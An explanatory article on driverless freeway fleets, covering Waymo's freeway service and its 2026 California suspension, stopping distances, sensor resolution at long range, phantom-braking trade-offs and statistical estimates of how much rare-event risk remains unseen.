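# Rare events in driverless freeway driving and the safety case for self-driving fleets

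## What a driverless freeway fleet is and how it drives

A driverless freeway fleet is a group of cars or trucks that one company runs on high-speed roads with nobody at the wheel. A freeway is a road with ramps, separated directions of traffic and no crossings, such as an American interstate; any other public road is a surface street. Robotaxi companies carry passengers, while trucking companies such as Aurora haul freight over long interstate routes. The largest robotaxi company in the United States is Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo carried the public on freeways from November 2025 to November 2026, with one interruption. The vehicles in a fleet share their software, so a gap in it can affect any vehicle that meets the same situation, unlike a weakness in one human driver.

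### Supervised and unsupervised driving

Many new cars can hold a lane and keep their distance on a freeway. This is driver assistance, which requires a person to watch the road the whole time and step in when the system gets something wrong. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts automation into six levels. At level 0, the human does all the driving. Level 1 systems control either steering or speed, and level 2 systems control both, always with a driver supervising. At level 3, the driver may look away but must take over on request. A level 4 system needs nobody to take over within the conditions it is built for. If it cannot continue the trip, it must reach a minimal risk condition by itself, meaning a stable state, usually a stop. A level 5 system would do the same anywhere and at any time.

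A driverless fleet needs level 4 automation. The hardware and software that do the whole driving task, without a human ready to take over, are usually called an automated driving system (ADS). People may still advise the system remotely when it sends a request, which the industry calls remote assistance.

Google began its self-driving project, which later became Waymo, in 2009. By 2013 its cars could navigate freeways with an employee supervising, according to Lee (2025) in *Waymo is finally ready for freeway service*. Lee writes that a supervised freeway system is fairly easy to build but that removing the driver is very difficult. Public freeway rides with an empty driver's seat did not begin until 2025. In August 2026 Waymo called the plan of evolving driver assistance into full self-driving a "false summit". Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, read the remark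 as aimed at Tesla.

That argument has some merit, although Waymo has an obvious commercial interest in it. On supervised drives a person can take over from the system, and Waymo notes in its *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), a filing with California regulators, that its trained drivers are more likely to do so in atypical traffic. A long supervised record can therefore contain little evidence of how the system handles unusual situations, unless engineers reconstruct afterwards what it would have done on its own.

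### One lane change, step by step

Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 65 mph (29 metres a second) in the right lane and approaching a slow truck. The left lane is empty except for a car 60 metres back doing 80 mph.

The vehicle first senses its surroundings. Cameras record colour, lane paint and brake lights. Lidar measures the distance to each surface by sending out laser pulses and timing their return. Radar measures both distance and speed, including in rain and fog. Perception software merges the readings into a list of objects, each with a position, size, speed and label such as "truck" or "traffic cone".

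The software also matches the sensor readings against a detailed stored map to work out where the vehicle is in its lane. The map provides information the sensors can't yet pick up, such as the number of lanes past the next bend, the location of the exit ramp and the speed limit. Roadwork can make the map wrong in an evening, and the software then has to follow the sensor readings where they conflict with the map.

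For each nearby road user, prediction software computes several possible futures and gives each a probability. Two of these futures matter for the fast car. If it holds 80 mph through a five-second lane change, it gains about 34 metres on the robotaxi and ends up 26 metres behind, a distance it covers in less than a second. If its driver eases off steadily to 65 mph, the final gap is about 43 metres, or a second and a half.

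Planning software generates candidate paths and scores each one for collision risk, compliance with traffic law, comfort and progress. Here the best-scoring plan is probably to slow down behind the truck, let the car go by and then change lanes. A five-second lane change at 65 mph covers 145 metres, and the left lane has to be open for all of it.

Control software then converts the chosen path into steering, motor and brake commands, and corrects for wind, slope and tyre grip. The whole cycle repeats many times a second, so the system can abandon a lane change halfway if the fast car speeds up.

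This division into stages is a textbook one. Companies now train neural networks to do much of the work, and some train a single network across several stages, which can make it harder to tell afterwards where an error arose. The stages still help in analyzing unusual scenes, because the same scene can cause trouble at different points. For example, perception software may miss a row of cones, or it may detect every cone but the planner may have no good path among its candidates.

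### Where a fleet may drive, and the terms for what can go wrong

No operator builds an ADS for every road and all weather. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the operator designed the system. In California, a manufacturer must state its ODD when it applies to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for a permit, and the DMV grants the permit if it is satisfied that the vehicles pose no unreasonable risk. The state's Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may charge fares and reviews its plan for passenger safety, but leaves safe driving to the DMV. In August 2026, the commission approved an expansion of Waymo's service in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*. San Diego's transit agency had protested that stalled Waymo cars could block its buses and trolleys, but Huneycutt (2026) explained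 that the matter was outside the commission staff's authority.

Waymo's approved ODD covers freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways, at all speed limits and at any hour. It includes all rain and fog, and the only weather it excludes for driverless operation is widespread snow or ice on the road. Until 21 November 2025, Waymo could operate on the San Francisco Peninsula, in San José and mainly within the city limits of Los Angeles, as CBS News reported in *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. The DMV then added much more of the state, and Gizmodo lists 17 counties where the approved area now covers at least some part, from Sonoma and Sacramento down to San Diego. Other companies have much narrower approvals. In 2025, the California DMV's list of permit holders showed Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, limited to 40 mph in Foster City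 and 45 mph in San Francisco, and the Chinese company WeRide limited to 50 mph and to daytime.

An operator can stay well inside its approved ODD. California's first permit for testing without a safety driver, which Waymo received in 2018, allowed highways with 65 mph limits, according to Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018). Paying riders first used highways seven years later. Waymo also reserves the right to tighten its operating limits from day to day, by hour, by weather or around certain road features. It designs the ADS to be able to reach a minimal risk condition when a car meets something outside those limits.

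For freeway safety, the most important feature of an ODD is that it specifies categories such as road type, speed and weather rather than individual situations. Waymo's ODD does not exclude a lane that a crew has coned off, or a police officer holding back traffic. Those situations arise on approved roads at approved speeds, so the ADS is supposed to handle them.

An edge case is a situation that the system's training and testing covered thinly or not at all. It may look ordinary to people, who easily drive past traffic cones, for example. The long tail, or heavy tail, is the statistical pattern in which very many kinds of event are each rare but together too frequent to ignore. These events include a mattress in the lane, a wrong-way driver, and things nobody had listed in advance. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the operator has treated every hazard it knows about. A safety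 case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The operational design domain (ODD) largely defines that use, so the operator has more to prove when the ODD is broad.

### Who drives on freeways without a human

Freeways matter commercially because trips that avoid them can take much longer. Lee describes a 2023 race across the Phoenix area in which a human-supervised Tesla used Interstate 10 and covered 21 miles in about 26 minutes, while a Waymo car on surface streets took nearly 55.

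Waymo opened freeway rides to the public on 12 November 2025 in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles. In its announcement, *Taking riders further, safely with freeways*, Waymo cited millions of freeway miles driven with employees and guests aboard. Riders who had opted in to new features got access first, at any hour, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). The cars used the same software and sensors as on city streets, and Waymo added closed-course and simulation testing for freeway conditions. They travelled at up to the speed limit. A car that needed to pull over was meant to try to exit the freeway and stop in a safe spot on a nearby road. Waymo then had about 1,000 cars in the Bay Area, 700 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix. It later added freeway rides in Miami and Austin, bringing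 them to five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

All of those freeway rides are now on hold. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways on 11 November 2026, and that Waymo then paused the rides in its other markets too. The ban came after Waymo's cars repeatedly entered closed work zones and one tried to pass police who were slowing traffic. It covers driverless testing as well as passenger service, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). Waymo still tests on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel.

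No other robotaxi company appears to have filled the gap. Tesla reported that it had driven a million unsupervised robotaxi miles by early September 2026 (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). Those were presumably surface-street miles, because its driverless cars still did not use highways later that month. *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour* (Lambert, 2026) describes a rider whose trip took much longer as a result. Tesla had offered some highway rides in Austin in 2025, with a safety monitor in the driver's seat.

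Zoox gives rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco in vehicles without steering wheels. In July 2026 it won federal approval to charge for rides in up to 2,500 vehicles over two years, subject to state and local permission (Funk, 2026, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*). The speed caps on its 2025 California permit would have kept it off freeways there. The Chinese operator WeRide was already offering some highway rides in Abu Dhabi, with safety drivers on board, when Waymo launched its freeway rides in November 2025.

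In freight, Aurora is the clearest case of a company still operating on American freeways with nobody at the wheel. Herger (2026), in *Aurora Driverless Tractor Trailer on I-45*, posted a video of one of its trucks on that Texas interstate in October 2026 and remarked that driverless trucks on public roads remain rare. Aurora's trucks had covered 440,000 miles by June 2026, according to Paxton (2026) in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*. A busy long-haul truck covers about 100,000 miles a year, so four or five such trucks would drive that distance in a year. Aurora intends to grow much faster. FleetOwner reported in *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) that the company introduced a second generation of trucks in July 2026, that the carrier Hirschbach has agreed to buy 500 vehicles with Aurora's system, and that its manufacturing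 partner Roush aims to reach a production rate of 1,000 trucks a year by the end of 2026.

In September 2026, Kodiak, a competitor, planned to start driverless long-haul service by the end of the year and described its safety case as 93% complete, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). That figure measures how much of its safety argument Kodiak has finished, not how safe the trucks are. Volvo and its partners have also launched a service in Texas, FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reported in October, though trucks announced as "autonomous" often still have a person in the cab.

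California began allowing heavy autonomous vehicles on its roads only in April 2026, under new rules (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits to test trucks there in August, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed (Popa, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, 2026).

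## Why freeways are simpler than city streets but harder to drive without a human

Robotaxi companies started on city streets and came to freeways later, if at all, even though freeways seem simpler to drive. Freeways have no crossings or oncoming traffic, so a car has no traffic lights to obey and no left turns to judge, and it seldom meets pedestrians or cyclists. Lee describes the job as staying in the lane and keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Jain, an expert LAist consulted about Waymo's plans for Los Angeles, similarly argued that a freeway presents fewer variables and that ordinary cars already on sale can manage the main ones.

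Human driving is also less deadly per mile on interstates. In 2024, the latest year with a breakdown by type of road, American interstates had 0.57 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, against 1.19 for all roads, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Our Nation's Highways 2026* (2026). Robotaxis work mostly in cities, so the urban figures matter more. The rates below are the deaths in the agency's *Persons Fatally Injured in Motor Vehicle Crashes* (2026) divided by the mileage in its *Functional System Travel* (2025).

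| Type of road, 2024 | Deaths | Billion miles driven | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban interstates | 3,095 | 583 | 0.53 |
| Other urban freeways and expressways | 1,309 | 263 | 0.50 |
| Other urban principal arterials | 7,990 | 478 | 1.67 |
| Urban minor arterials | 5,903 | 407 | 1.45 |
| Urban local streets | 1,785 | 299 | 0.60 |
| Rural interstates | 1,783 | 272 | 0.66 |

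The arterials in the table are a city's main through roads, mostly with junctions and traffic lights. The larger ones are about three times as deadly per mile as urban freeways. Local streets have children, parked cars and driveways, but their death rate is close to that of freeways, presumably because people drive slowly there. States estimate local mileage from models, so that rate is less certain than the others. The national death rate fell again in 2025, to an estimated 1.10 per 100 million miles (Overdrive, *Traffic fatalities trend down in 2025*), but this early estimate isn't broken down by road type.

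On urban freeways of both kinds, one person dies for about every 190 million miles of driving. Freeways keep deaths this rare at high speed by keeping nearly everything a car might hit out of its way, but a driverless car faces difficulty when something does get in the way.

### What speed does to distance and time

A braking vehicle covers a distance of

d = v × t + v²/(2a)

before it stops. Here v is its speed, t is the response time before the brakes take hold, and a is the deceleration. Suppose a robotaxi responds in 0.5 seconds, about a third of the time an attentive person might need, and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road.

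At 25 mph (11.2 metres a second), the car travels 5.6 metres while responding and 8.9 while braking, about 15 metres in total. At 65 mph (29.1 metres a second), it travels 14.5 metres while responding and 60.3 while braking, about 75 in total. The stopping distance is five times as long at 2.6 times the speed because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Kinetic energy grows the same way, so the car must lose 6.8 times as much energy to stop from 65 mph.

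Late detection is also more dangerous at higher speeds. A car travelling at 65 mph that starts to respond 50 metres from an obstacle, instead of 75, hits it at about 42 mph. A car travelling at 25 mph that is late by the same proportion, responding at 10 metres instead of 15, hits it at about 18 mph.

These figures assume good conditions. On a wet road that limits braking to 4 metres per second squared, stopping from 65 mph takes about 120 metres. Heavy trucks need even more room. A fully loaded truck takes 150 to 200 metres or more to stop from 120 km/h (75 mph), according to *TruckDrive* (Ghilotti, Palladin and colleagues, 2026), a collection of highway sensor recordings from the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics and Princeton University.

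A wrong-way driver leaves the least time to react. Two cars approaching each other at 65 mph close at 58 metres a second and cover a gap of 200 metres in about 3.4 seconds. Braking alone can't prevent the crash. If the robotaxi brakes as hard as it can from that distance and the other driver does nothing, the robotaxi will have slowed to about 5 mph when the other car hits it at 65 mph. The robotaxi has to leave the other car's path, so its software also needs to detect immediately whether the next lane or the shoulder is free.

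### How much of a tyre the sensors pick up

A car travelling at 65 mph with an obstacle 75 metres ahead has room only for an emergency stop. At 150 metres, it can brake gently, at about 3 metres per second squared, or make one five-second lane change. At 250 metres, it can wait three or four seconds for a gap in the next lane before changing lanes.

How much a sensor picks up at those distances depends on its angular resolution. The cameras on the *TruckDrive* truck have 3,848 pixels across 52.8 degrees, or about 73 per degree. Its long-range lidar has about 100 scan lines over 30 degrees, so the lines are about 0.3 degrees apart. The table applies these figures to a tyre lying flat on the road, 65 centimetres wide and 20 high, and to the rear of a car. The spacing between lidar points along each line is assumed to be 0.18 degrees, the same as on the truck's short-range lidar.

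| Distance | Camera pixels on the tyre | Lidar points on the tyre, average per sweep | Lidar points on a car's rear, per sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 m | 36 × 11 | 1.4 | 30 |
| 150 m | 18 × 6 | 0.4 | 7 |
| 250 m | 11 × 3 | 0.1 | 3 |

At 150 metres the scan lines are 79 centimetres apart, so most sweeps miss the tyre. The software can combine several sweeps, but Narasimhan, Vhavle and colleagues (2026) calculate in *AevaScenes* that waiting for five takes half a second, or about 13 metres of travel at 60 mph. At 150 metres, five sweeps would put about two points on the tyre.

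The estimate for a car agrees with their observation that, in widely used datasets, the number of points per object falls to single digits beyond about 150 metres. Their own sensors averaged 13 to 15 points per object between 200 and 400 metres. Those sensors also measure how fast each point is moving towards or away from the car, which doubled one detector's accuracy on moving cars beyond 200 metres. This probably helps much less with a tyre lying still, because it moves no differently from the asphalt around it. Slender objects are also harder to detect than bulky ones. In *MR-LiDAR* (2026), a test of lidar units mounted beside a road, a bicycle at about 20 metres returned as many points as a car at about 40.

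Dark objects are harder to detect than these counts suggest, because the counts include laser pulses that may return too weakly to register. For a surface larger than the beam, the returning light is proportional to the surface's reflectivity and falls with the square of the distance. A lidar that can just detect a white panel reflecting 80% of the light at 400 metres can therefore detect a black tyre reflecting 5% only up to about 100 metres. The tyre still covers the same number of pixels in the camera image, but at night they may be nearly the same shade as the road.

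A driverless car's cameras can also capture an object without the system recognising it. Small road hazards fill very little of the image and come in every shape, as the 2016 paper that introduced *Lost and Found*, an early dataset of such hazards, describes. Some are harmless, like a flat piece of wood. A decade later, Ghilotti and colleagues trained well-known research models on their highway recordings and compared results within 50 metres with results at 150 to 250 metres. The detection score fell from 32% to 23% for a model using both cameras and lidar, and from 36% to 0.3% for a camera-only model. In the farther range, methods that judge distance from a pair of cameras were off by 20 metres or more on average.

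Part of the loss comes from limited computing power. The camera models could only handle images shrunk threefold, so a tyre at 150 metres was about 6 pixels wide and 2 high. Many models also represent the road as a grid seen from above, and covering a longer road with the same number of cells makes each cell bigger. In one of the planning models, the cells were 1.25 metres across, about twice the width of the tyre.

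These were research models, and operators don't publish equivalent results for their own systems. The scores are good evidence that long-range detection is difficult, but they don't show how well Waymo or Aurora does it. The range needed is also debatable. Narasimhan and colleagues, most of whom work for the lidar maker Aeva, argue for detecting obstacles at 400 metres when driving at 60 mph. That gives about 15 seconds of warning and is six times the emergency stopping distance. A car can probably manage with less, but the case for 400 metres is much stronger for a loaded truck.

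### Braking for things that are not there

Perception software's detections are never certain, so engineers have to choose a confidence threshold for braking. Raising the threshold makes the car brake less often for plastic bags, shadows and overhead signs, but it also makes the car miss more real obstacles, such as tyres.

Deciding when to brake is harder because real obstacles are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that an obstacle blocks the lane once in 100,000 miles, and that the car passes two harmless things a mile that look like obstacles. Software that misjudges only one in 100,000 of those harmless things will still brake falsely twice for every real obstacle.

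On a freeway, each of those false alarms can cause a crash. Say a robotaxi travelling at 65 mph brakes at full force for a shadow while another car follows 25 metres behind, a gap of just under a second. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes just as hard, the car will still be going about 23 mph faster than the robotaxi when it hits.

Ford's driver-assistance system shows how one manufacturer settled this trade-off. The National Transportation Safety Board investigated two fatal crashes in 2024 in which a Ford was steering itself under a driver's supervision. According to its *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026), Ford designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car is traveling above 65 mph. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Collisions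 Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) gives the threshold as 62 mph. Ford reasoned that sensors at long range can mistake signs, overpasses and bridge supports for stopped vehicles, and that braking suddenly for no reason endangers the traffic behind.

Both Fords hit stationary cars at night, at 75 and 72 mph, and three people died. Neither the drivers nor the cars had braked. Automatic emergency braking, a separate function, needs high confidence from radar and camera combined, and Ford told the investigators that it wouldn't expect current systems to reach that level in such conditions.

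Using more kinds of sensor can ease the trade-off between missed obstacles and false alarms. For example, a camera and a radar might each miss one obstacle in 100 and raise one false alarm per 10,000 harmless objects, with their errors unrelated. If the car brakes only when both detect an obstacle, it has almost no false alarms but misses about two obstacles in 100. If it brakes when either does, it misses only one in 10,000 but has about twice as many false alarms as with one sensor alone. If it also has an equally good lidar and brakes when at least two of the three sensors detect an obstacle, it misses about three obstacles in 10,000 and has about three false alarms per 100 million harmless objects.

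Real systems weigh the evidence in subtler ways, and their sensors' errors are related. For example, a black tyre on a dark road is hard for both the camera and the lidar to detect. Still, the calculation helps in judging a well-known objection from Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk. He argued that disagreements between sensors increase risk and that this was why "Waymos can't drive on highways", according to eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides in the US* (2025). Disagreement is a real problem with two sensors because the software has to decide which one is right, but a third sensor makes it easier to resolve.

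### When slowing down is the dangerous choice

In a city, an ADS that can't make sense of a scene can slow to a crawl or stop. It may block a bus and annoy people, but the drivers behind it are going perhaps 25 mph and need about 26 metres to stop, including a reaction time of 1.5 seconds. A driver going 70 mph on a freeway needs about 117 metres, and may not see the stopped car that far ahead if another vehicle hides it.

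In both Ford crashes, a car ahead of the Ford had swerved around the stationary vehicles moments before the impact. All three people who died were drivers of stationary cars, while the Ford drivers had minor injuries. A robotaxi that stops in a freeway lane puts its passengers in the same danger, and it may have to drive some distance to find a safer place to stop.

Driving much more slowly than everyone else carries a milder form of the same risk, because other drivers have to brake or change lanes to get past. A driverless car may do this even when nothing is wrong. eWeek reports that Waymo's cars exceed the speed limit only in extraordinary circumstances, and then by a few miles an hour. Lee points out that because speeding is so common on freeways, the cars may move significantly slower than the traffic around them.

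Slowing from 65 to 55 mph shortens a car's stopping distance by a quarter, from 75 metres to about 56. Braking at 1 metre per second squared, which is gentle enough not to surprise anyone, the car takes 4.5 seconds and about 120 metres to slow down that much. To do this and still have room to stop, the software has to notice that something may be wrong 200 metres or more ahead, where a tyre in the road returns almost no lidar points.

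### Easy to learn, hard to master

When Waymo opened its freeway service in 2025, its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov called freeway driving "very easy to learn, but very hard to master" without a human driver as a backup and at scale. KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport* quotes a written version of the remark, "easy to conceive, yet hard to truly master". The remark flatters Waymo, which had just announced that it could do this, but the numbers mostly support it.

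Routine freeway driving is simple enough that Google's supervised cars managed it early. Nearly all of a freeway trip consists of steering between lane markings and following the car ahead, and a system that does only this can appear very good for thousands of miles.

Ford could design its cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles at high speed only because the driver was supposed to brake for them. When the highway safety agency reviewed Ford's systems, it identified 32 crashes and 2,004 reports that involved no crash. In the reports without a crash, it found a pattern of complaints that the cruise control had failed to react to a stopped or slow vehicle, often leaving the driver to brake hard. Those trips would count as successes if only crashes were counted, but without a driver, some would presumably have ended in a collision.

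Human supervision can hide how often self-driving software makes dangerous mistakes. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a system makes a dangerous mistake once every 10,000 miles and its driver catches 999 of every 1,000. The supervised car crashes once every 10 million miles. Without the driver, the same software would crash once every 10,000 miles. The supervised car's crash record can't show how much of its safety comes from the software and how much from the driver.

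People are not very reliable supervisors either, as the two fatal crashes showed. Ford's system counted a driver as distracted only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and a brief glance at the road reset the timer. At 75 mph, a car covers nearly 170 metres in five seconds. This unreliability is a good argument for removing the human supervisor, but only once the software can handle the situations the human was there for.

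Human driving on urban freeways averages one death per 190 million miles. Waymo gave employees and their guests freeway rides for more than a year before the public launch, and had logged millions of freeway miles by then. Those miles provided a lot of practice at ordinary driving but very little evidence about fatal crashes. A fleet with five times the human death rate would still have about a three-in-four chance of driving 10 million freeway miles without a death.

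## Why rare events can make up most of the remaining risk

As engineers improve a self-driving fleet, the risk that is left shifts towards events that seldom happen. A fleet's risk per mile is a sum over every kind of event it can meet:

risk = Σ fᵢ × pᵢ × sᵢ

Here fᵢ is how often event i occurs per mile, pᵢ is the chance that the ADS fails to handle it, and sᵢ is the average harm when it fails.

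In a hypothetical example, an ADS faces two events that lead to equally harmful crashes. A car ahead brakes hard once every 100 miles, and the ADS fails to stop in time once in 100,000 tries, causing one crash every 10 million miles. An unusual kind of road closure occurs once every 10 million miles, and the ADS handles it wrongly half the time, causing one crash every 20 million miles. The closure therefore causes a third of the crashes. Engineers have plenty of recordings of braking cars to learn from. If they cut the braking failure rate tenfold, total crashes fall by 60%, and the closure causes five-sixths of the remaining crashes even though its own crash rate hasn't changed.

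The number of hazards that engineers have fixed is therefore a poor measure of safety. ISO 21448, the international standard for hazards that arise when nothing has broken, calls for an argument about how probable and how harmful the hazardous scenarios are, as well as how many there are (*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, 2024).

In insurance, a heavy tail usually means a few enormous losses. Even these are limited, according to the forum post *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, because an insurer can't lose more than everything it covers. The largest possible loss from a single car crash is much smaller. In driving, safety researchers worry instead about the number of different rare events.

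### Two fleets with the same surprise rate

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, presented to a NASA workshop, Philip Koopman (2018) imagined a company whose cars meet a dangerous surprise every million miles, and asked how much a billion miles of testing would help. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, testers see each kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, testers see about 1% of them. Fixing those increases the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to only 1.01 million.

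Two hypothetical fleets each meet an unexpected hazard once every 10,000 miles on average at first. The first fleet faces 10 kinds of hazard that each occur once per 100,000 miles, and the second faces 100,000 kinds that each occur once per billion miles. In both fleets, engineers fix each kind of hazard perfectly the first time a car meets it. If hazards occur independently and at a steady rate, the chance that a kind occurring once every L miles stays unseen for m miles is e^(−m/L).

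The table gives the average distance between the remaining surprises. Its last column adds a third fleet, whose hazards fall into five groups that each cause a fifth of the surprises. The first group has 2 kinds of hazard that each occur once per 100,000 miles, the second has 20 that each occur once per million miles, and so on up to the fifth, which has 20,000 that each occur once per billion miles.

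| Miles driven | 10 kinds | 100,000 kinds | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 miles | 10,000 miles | 10,000 miles |
| 1 million | almost certainly none left | 10,010 miles | 15,300 miles |
| 10 million | none left | 10,100 miles | 22,100 miles |
| 100 million | none left | 11,100 miles | 39,300 miles |
| 1 billion | none left | 27,200 miles | 136,000 miles |

The first fleet has solved its problem after a million miles. The second has made little progress by then, and 37% of its hazards are still unseen after a billion miles. Real roads are probably more like the mixture, where early progress is misleadingly fast. The first million miles remove about a third of the surprises, but removing each further fifth takes about ten times as much driving as the one before.

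A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week needs nearly five years to cover a billion miles. Koopman's blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that a heavy tail of rare events could defeat a development process of driving, finding failures and fixing them. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) adds that finding enough of the unknown hazards might cost more than any company can afford, even when all the evidence about known hazards looks good. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) concedes that nobody can find every edge case on the road, and gives this as a reason to search for them in simulation.

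The table also assumes that repairs work. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, points out that training a system on a hazard may not fix the problem, and cites a news report about a school district that tried without success to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for school buses. He speculates that unwanted behavior is harder to remove from systems in which one neural network does most of the driving.

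### How likely the next surprise is to be new

Nobody can look up how many kinds of hazard a freeway holds. Counting how often each known hazard has occurred doesn't help directly either, because those frequencies add up to 100% and leave nothing for hazards nobody has met. Statisticians call the neglected share the missing mass, and *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) sets out the classic way to estimate it, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and which also bears Alan Turing's name:

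chance that the next event is new ≈ n₁ / n

Here n is the number of events in the log and n₁ is the number of kinds that appear in it exactly once. To see why this works, we can imagine moving each event in turn to the end of the log. The event would be new there only if no other event in the log is of its kind, so n₁/n is the share of events that would have been new if they had come last.

With this estimate, engineers can tell the first two fleets apart early. After a million miles, each has logged about 100 surprises. The first fleet's log contains ten kinds that appear about ten times each, so n₁ is zero or close to it. The second fleet's log contains about 100 different kinds, with a 5% chance that any has repeated, so the next surprise is almost sure to be new. After a billion miles, the second fleet has logged about 100,000 surprises, and about 37,000 of them are of a kind seen only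 once. The estimate is then 37%, or one new hazard every 27,000 miles, as in the table. The method works only if engineers keep logging hazards after fixing them.

The weak point is deciding what counts as a kind of event. A mattress in the lane on a wet night could be a new kind or just more debris, and the narrower the categories, the more events count as new. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, had software sort recorded highway traffic into categories. Finer categories described the traffic better but needed more data before the catalogue could count as complete. Their method also requires the analyst to assume how rare a missing category might be. That assumption strongly affects how far a fleet has to drive, because a 95% chance of seeing a kind of event at least once takes about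 three times the average distance between occurrences.

In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) suggest, among other definitions, a more practical one that counts a failure as new if the existing fixes would not have prevented it. If a developer recalculates the estimate every week and launches at the first low figure, that figure is likely to be low by chance. Their method avoids this problem by setting an upper limit on the chance of a new failure, and the limit stays valid however often the developer checks it. They tried the method on recordings of AI coding agents, where it gave tighter limits than simpler methods did.

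The method would be harder to apply to driving because its basic form assumes that the test conditions match the conditions of use, and an extension covers only differences that the developer can describe in advance. A log from Phoenix freeways is a poor guide to what vehicles will encounter on Miami's.

One sighting may also be too few for software that learns from examples. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts the Good-Turing estimate so that a situation counts as covered only after a minimum number of examples. If the second fleet needed three examples of each hazard, then after a billion miles 92% of its surprises would still come from hazards it had seen fewer than three times.

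### New combinations and gaps in the training data

Ordinary objects can combine in thousands of ways, so a tail can be heavy without thousands of bizarre objects. Koopman gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any decent training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but the right behaviour depends on how they are combined. Similarly, traffic cones on a freeway close a lane when they stand in a row on the asphalt, but are just cargo when they are stacked on a flatbed truck.

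Unusual scenes can be fairly common even when each particular combination of features is rare, because there are so many possible combinations. Suppose a freeway scene has 20 possible features, such as rain, low sun, a merging truck or a missing lane line, and each is present in one scene out of 20, independently of the rest. Any particular four would occur together once in 160,000 scenes. But there are 4,845 ways to choose four, and about one scene in 60 would contain at least four of the features. Most of these combinations are presumably harmless, since rain and a merging truck together call for much the same driving as either alone. The combinations that matter are those that change what the car should do.

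An event can also be common on the road but rare in the training data. Koopman defines edge cases only in terms of the training data, so such an event still counts as one. His team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones.

Construction zones are a more general example. Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dash2Sim* that data from instrumented fleets under-represents them. They rebuilt 4,244 work-zone scenes from dashcam videos shot in 17 American cities, then tested several planners in simulation on 2,201 of them, chosen because a replay of the human driver's route scored above 90 out of 100. The planners received perfect information about their surroundings. Three that had learned entirely from ordinary driving data scored between 18 and 33,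 one that followed hand-written rules scored 53, and a hybrid of learning and rules scored 57.5. All of them struggled to make the lane changes that the temporary layouts required. This is good evidence that having too little training data on a situation can hurt planning even when perception is perfect, though these were research planners.

Koopman argues that, equipment faults aside, any mistake by a driverless car means it has met an edge case. This is a useful reply to companies that excuse an incident by calling it rare. But it also makes the claim that edge cases cause the remaining crashes true by definition, and it doesn't establish whether there are 10 kinds of edge case or 100,000.

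Waymo has published one measurement of how rare difficult scenes are. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of 4,021 short driving clips from Waymo's own logs. To find candidates, the researchers combined hand-written rules with AI models that interpret images and text. They sorted driving into 11 categories, including construction, debris, special vehicles and cut-ins by other cars. Freeway scenes were most prominent among the cut-ins. In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of logs, the automatic search selected 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers kept about 30% of those, leaving 0.03% of the original miles.

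That figure amounts to about one mile in 3,000, so a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would cover more than 1,000 such miles in that time. The hazards in Koopman's second example are millions of times rarer. The search also started from categories and labels that Waymo already had, although the researchers added some scenes by hand. WOD-E2E therefore samples the more common kinds of rare event, which are unusual enough to be hard for a driving system but frequent enough to collect.

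### What a larger fleet meets

In June 2026 Waymo reported that it was driving more than 4 million miles every week. At that pace, an event that occurs once per 10 million miles would happen about every two and a half weeks. By late November the fleet was driving about 6 million miles a week, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch, which would cut the interval to about 12 days.

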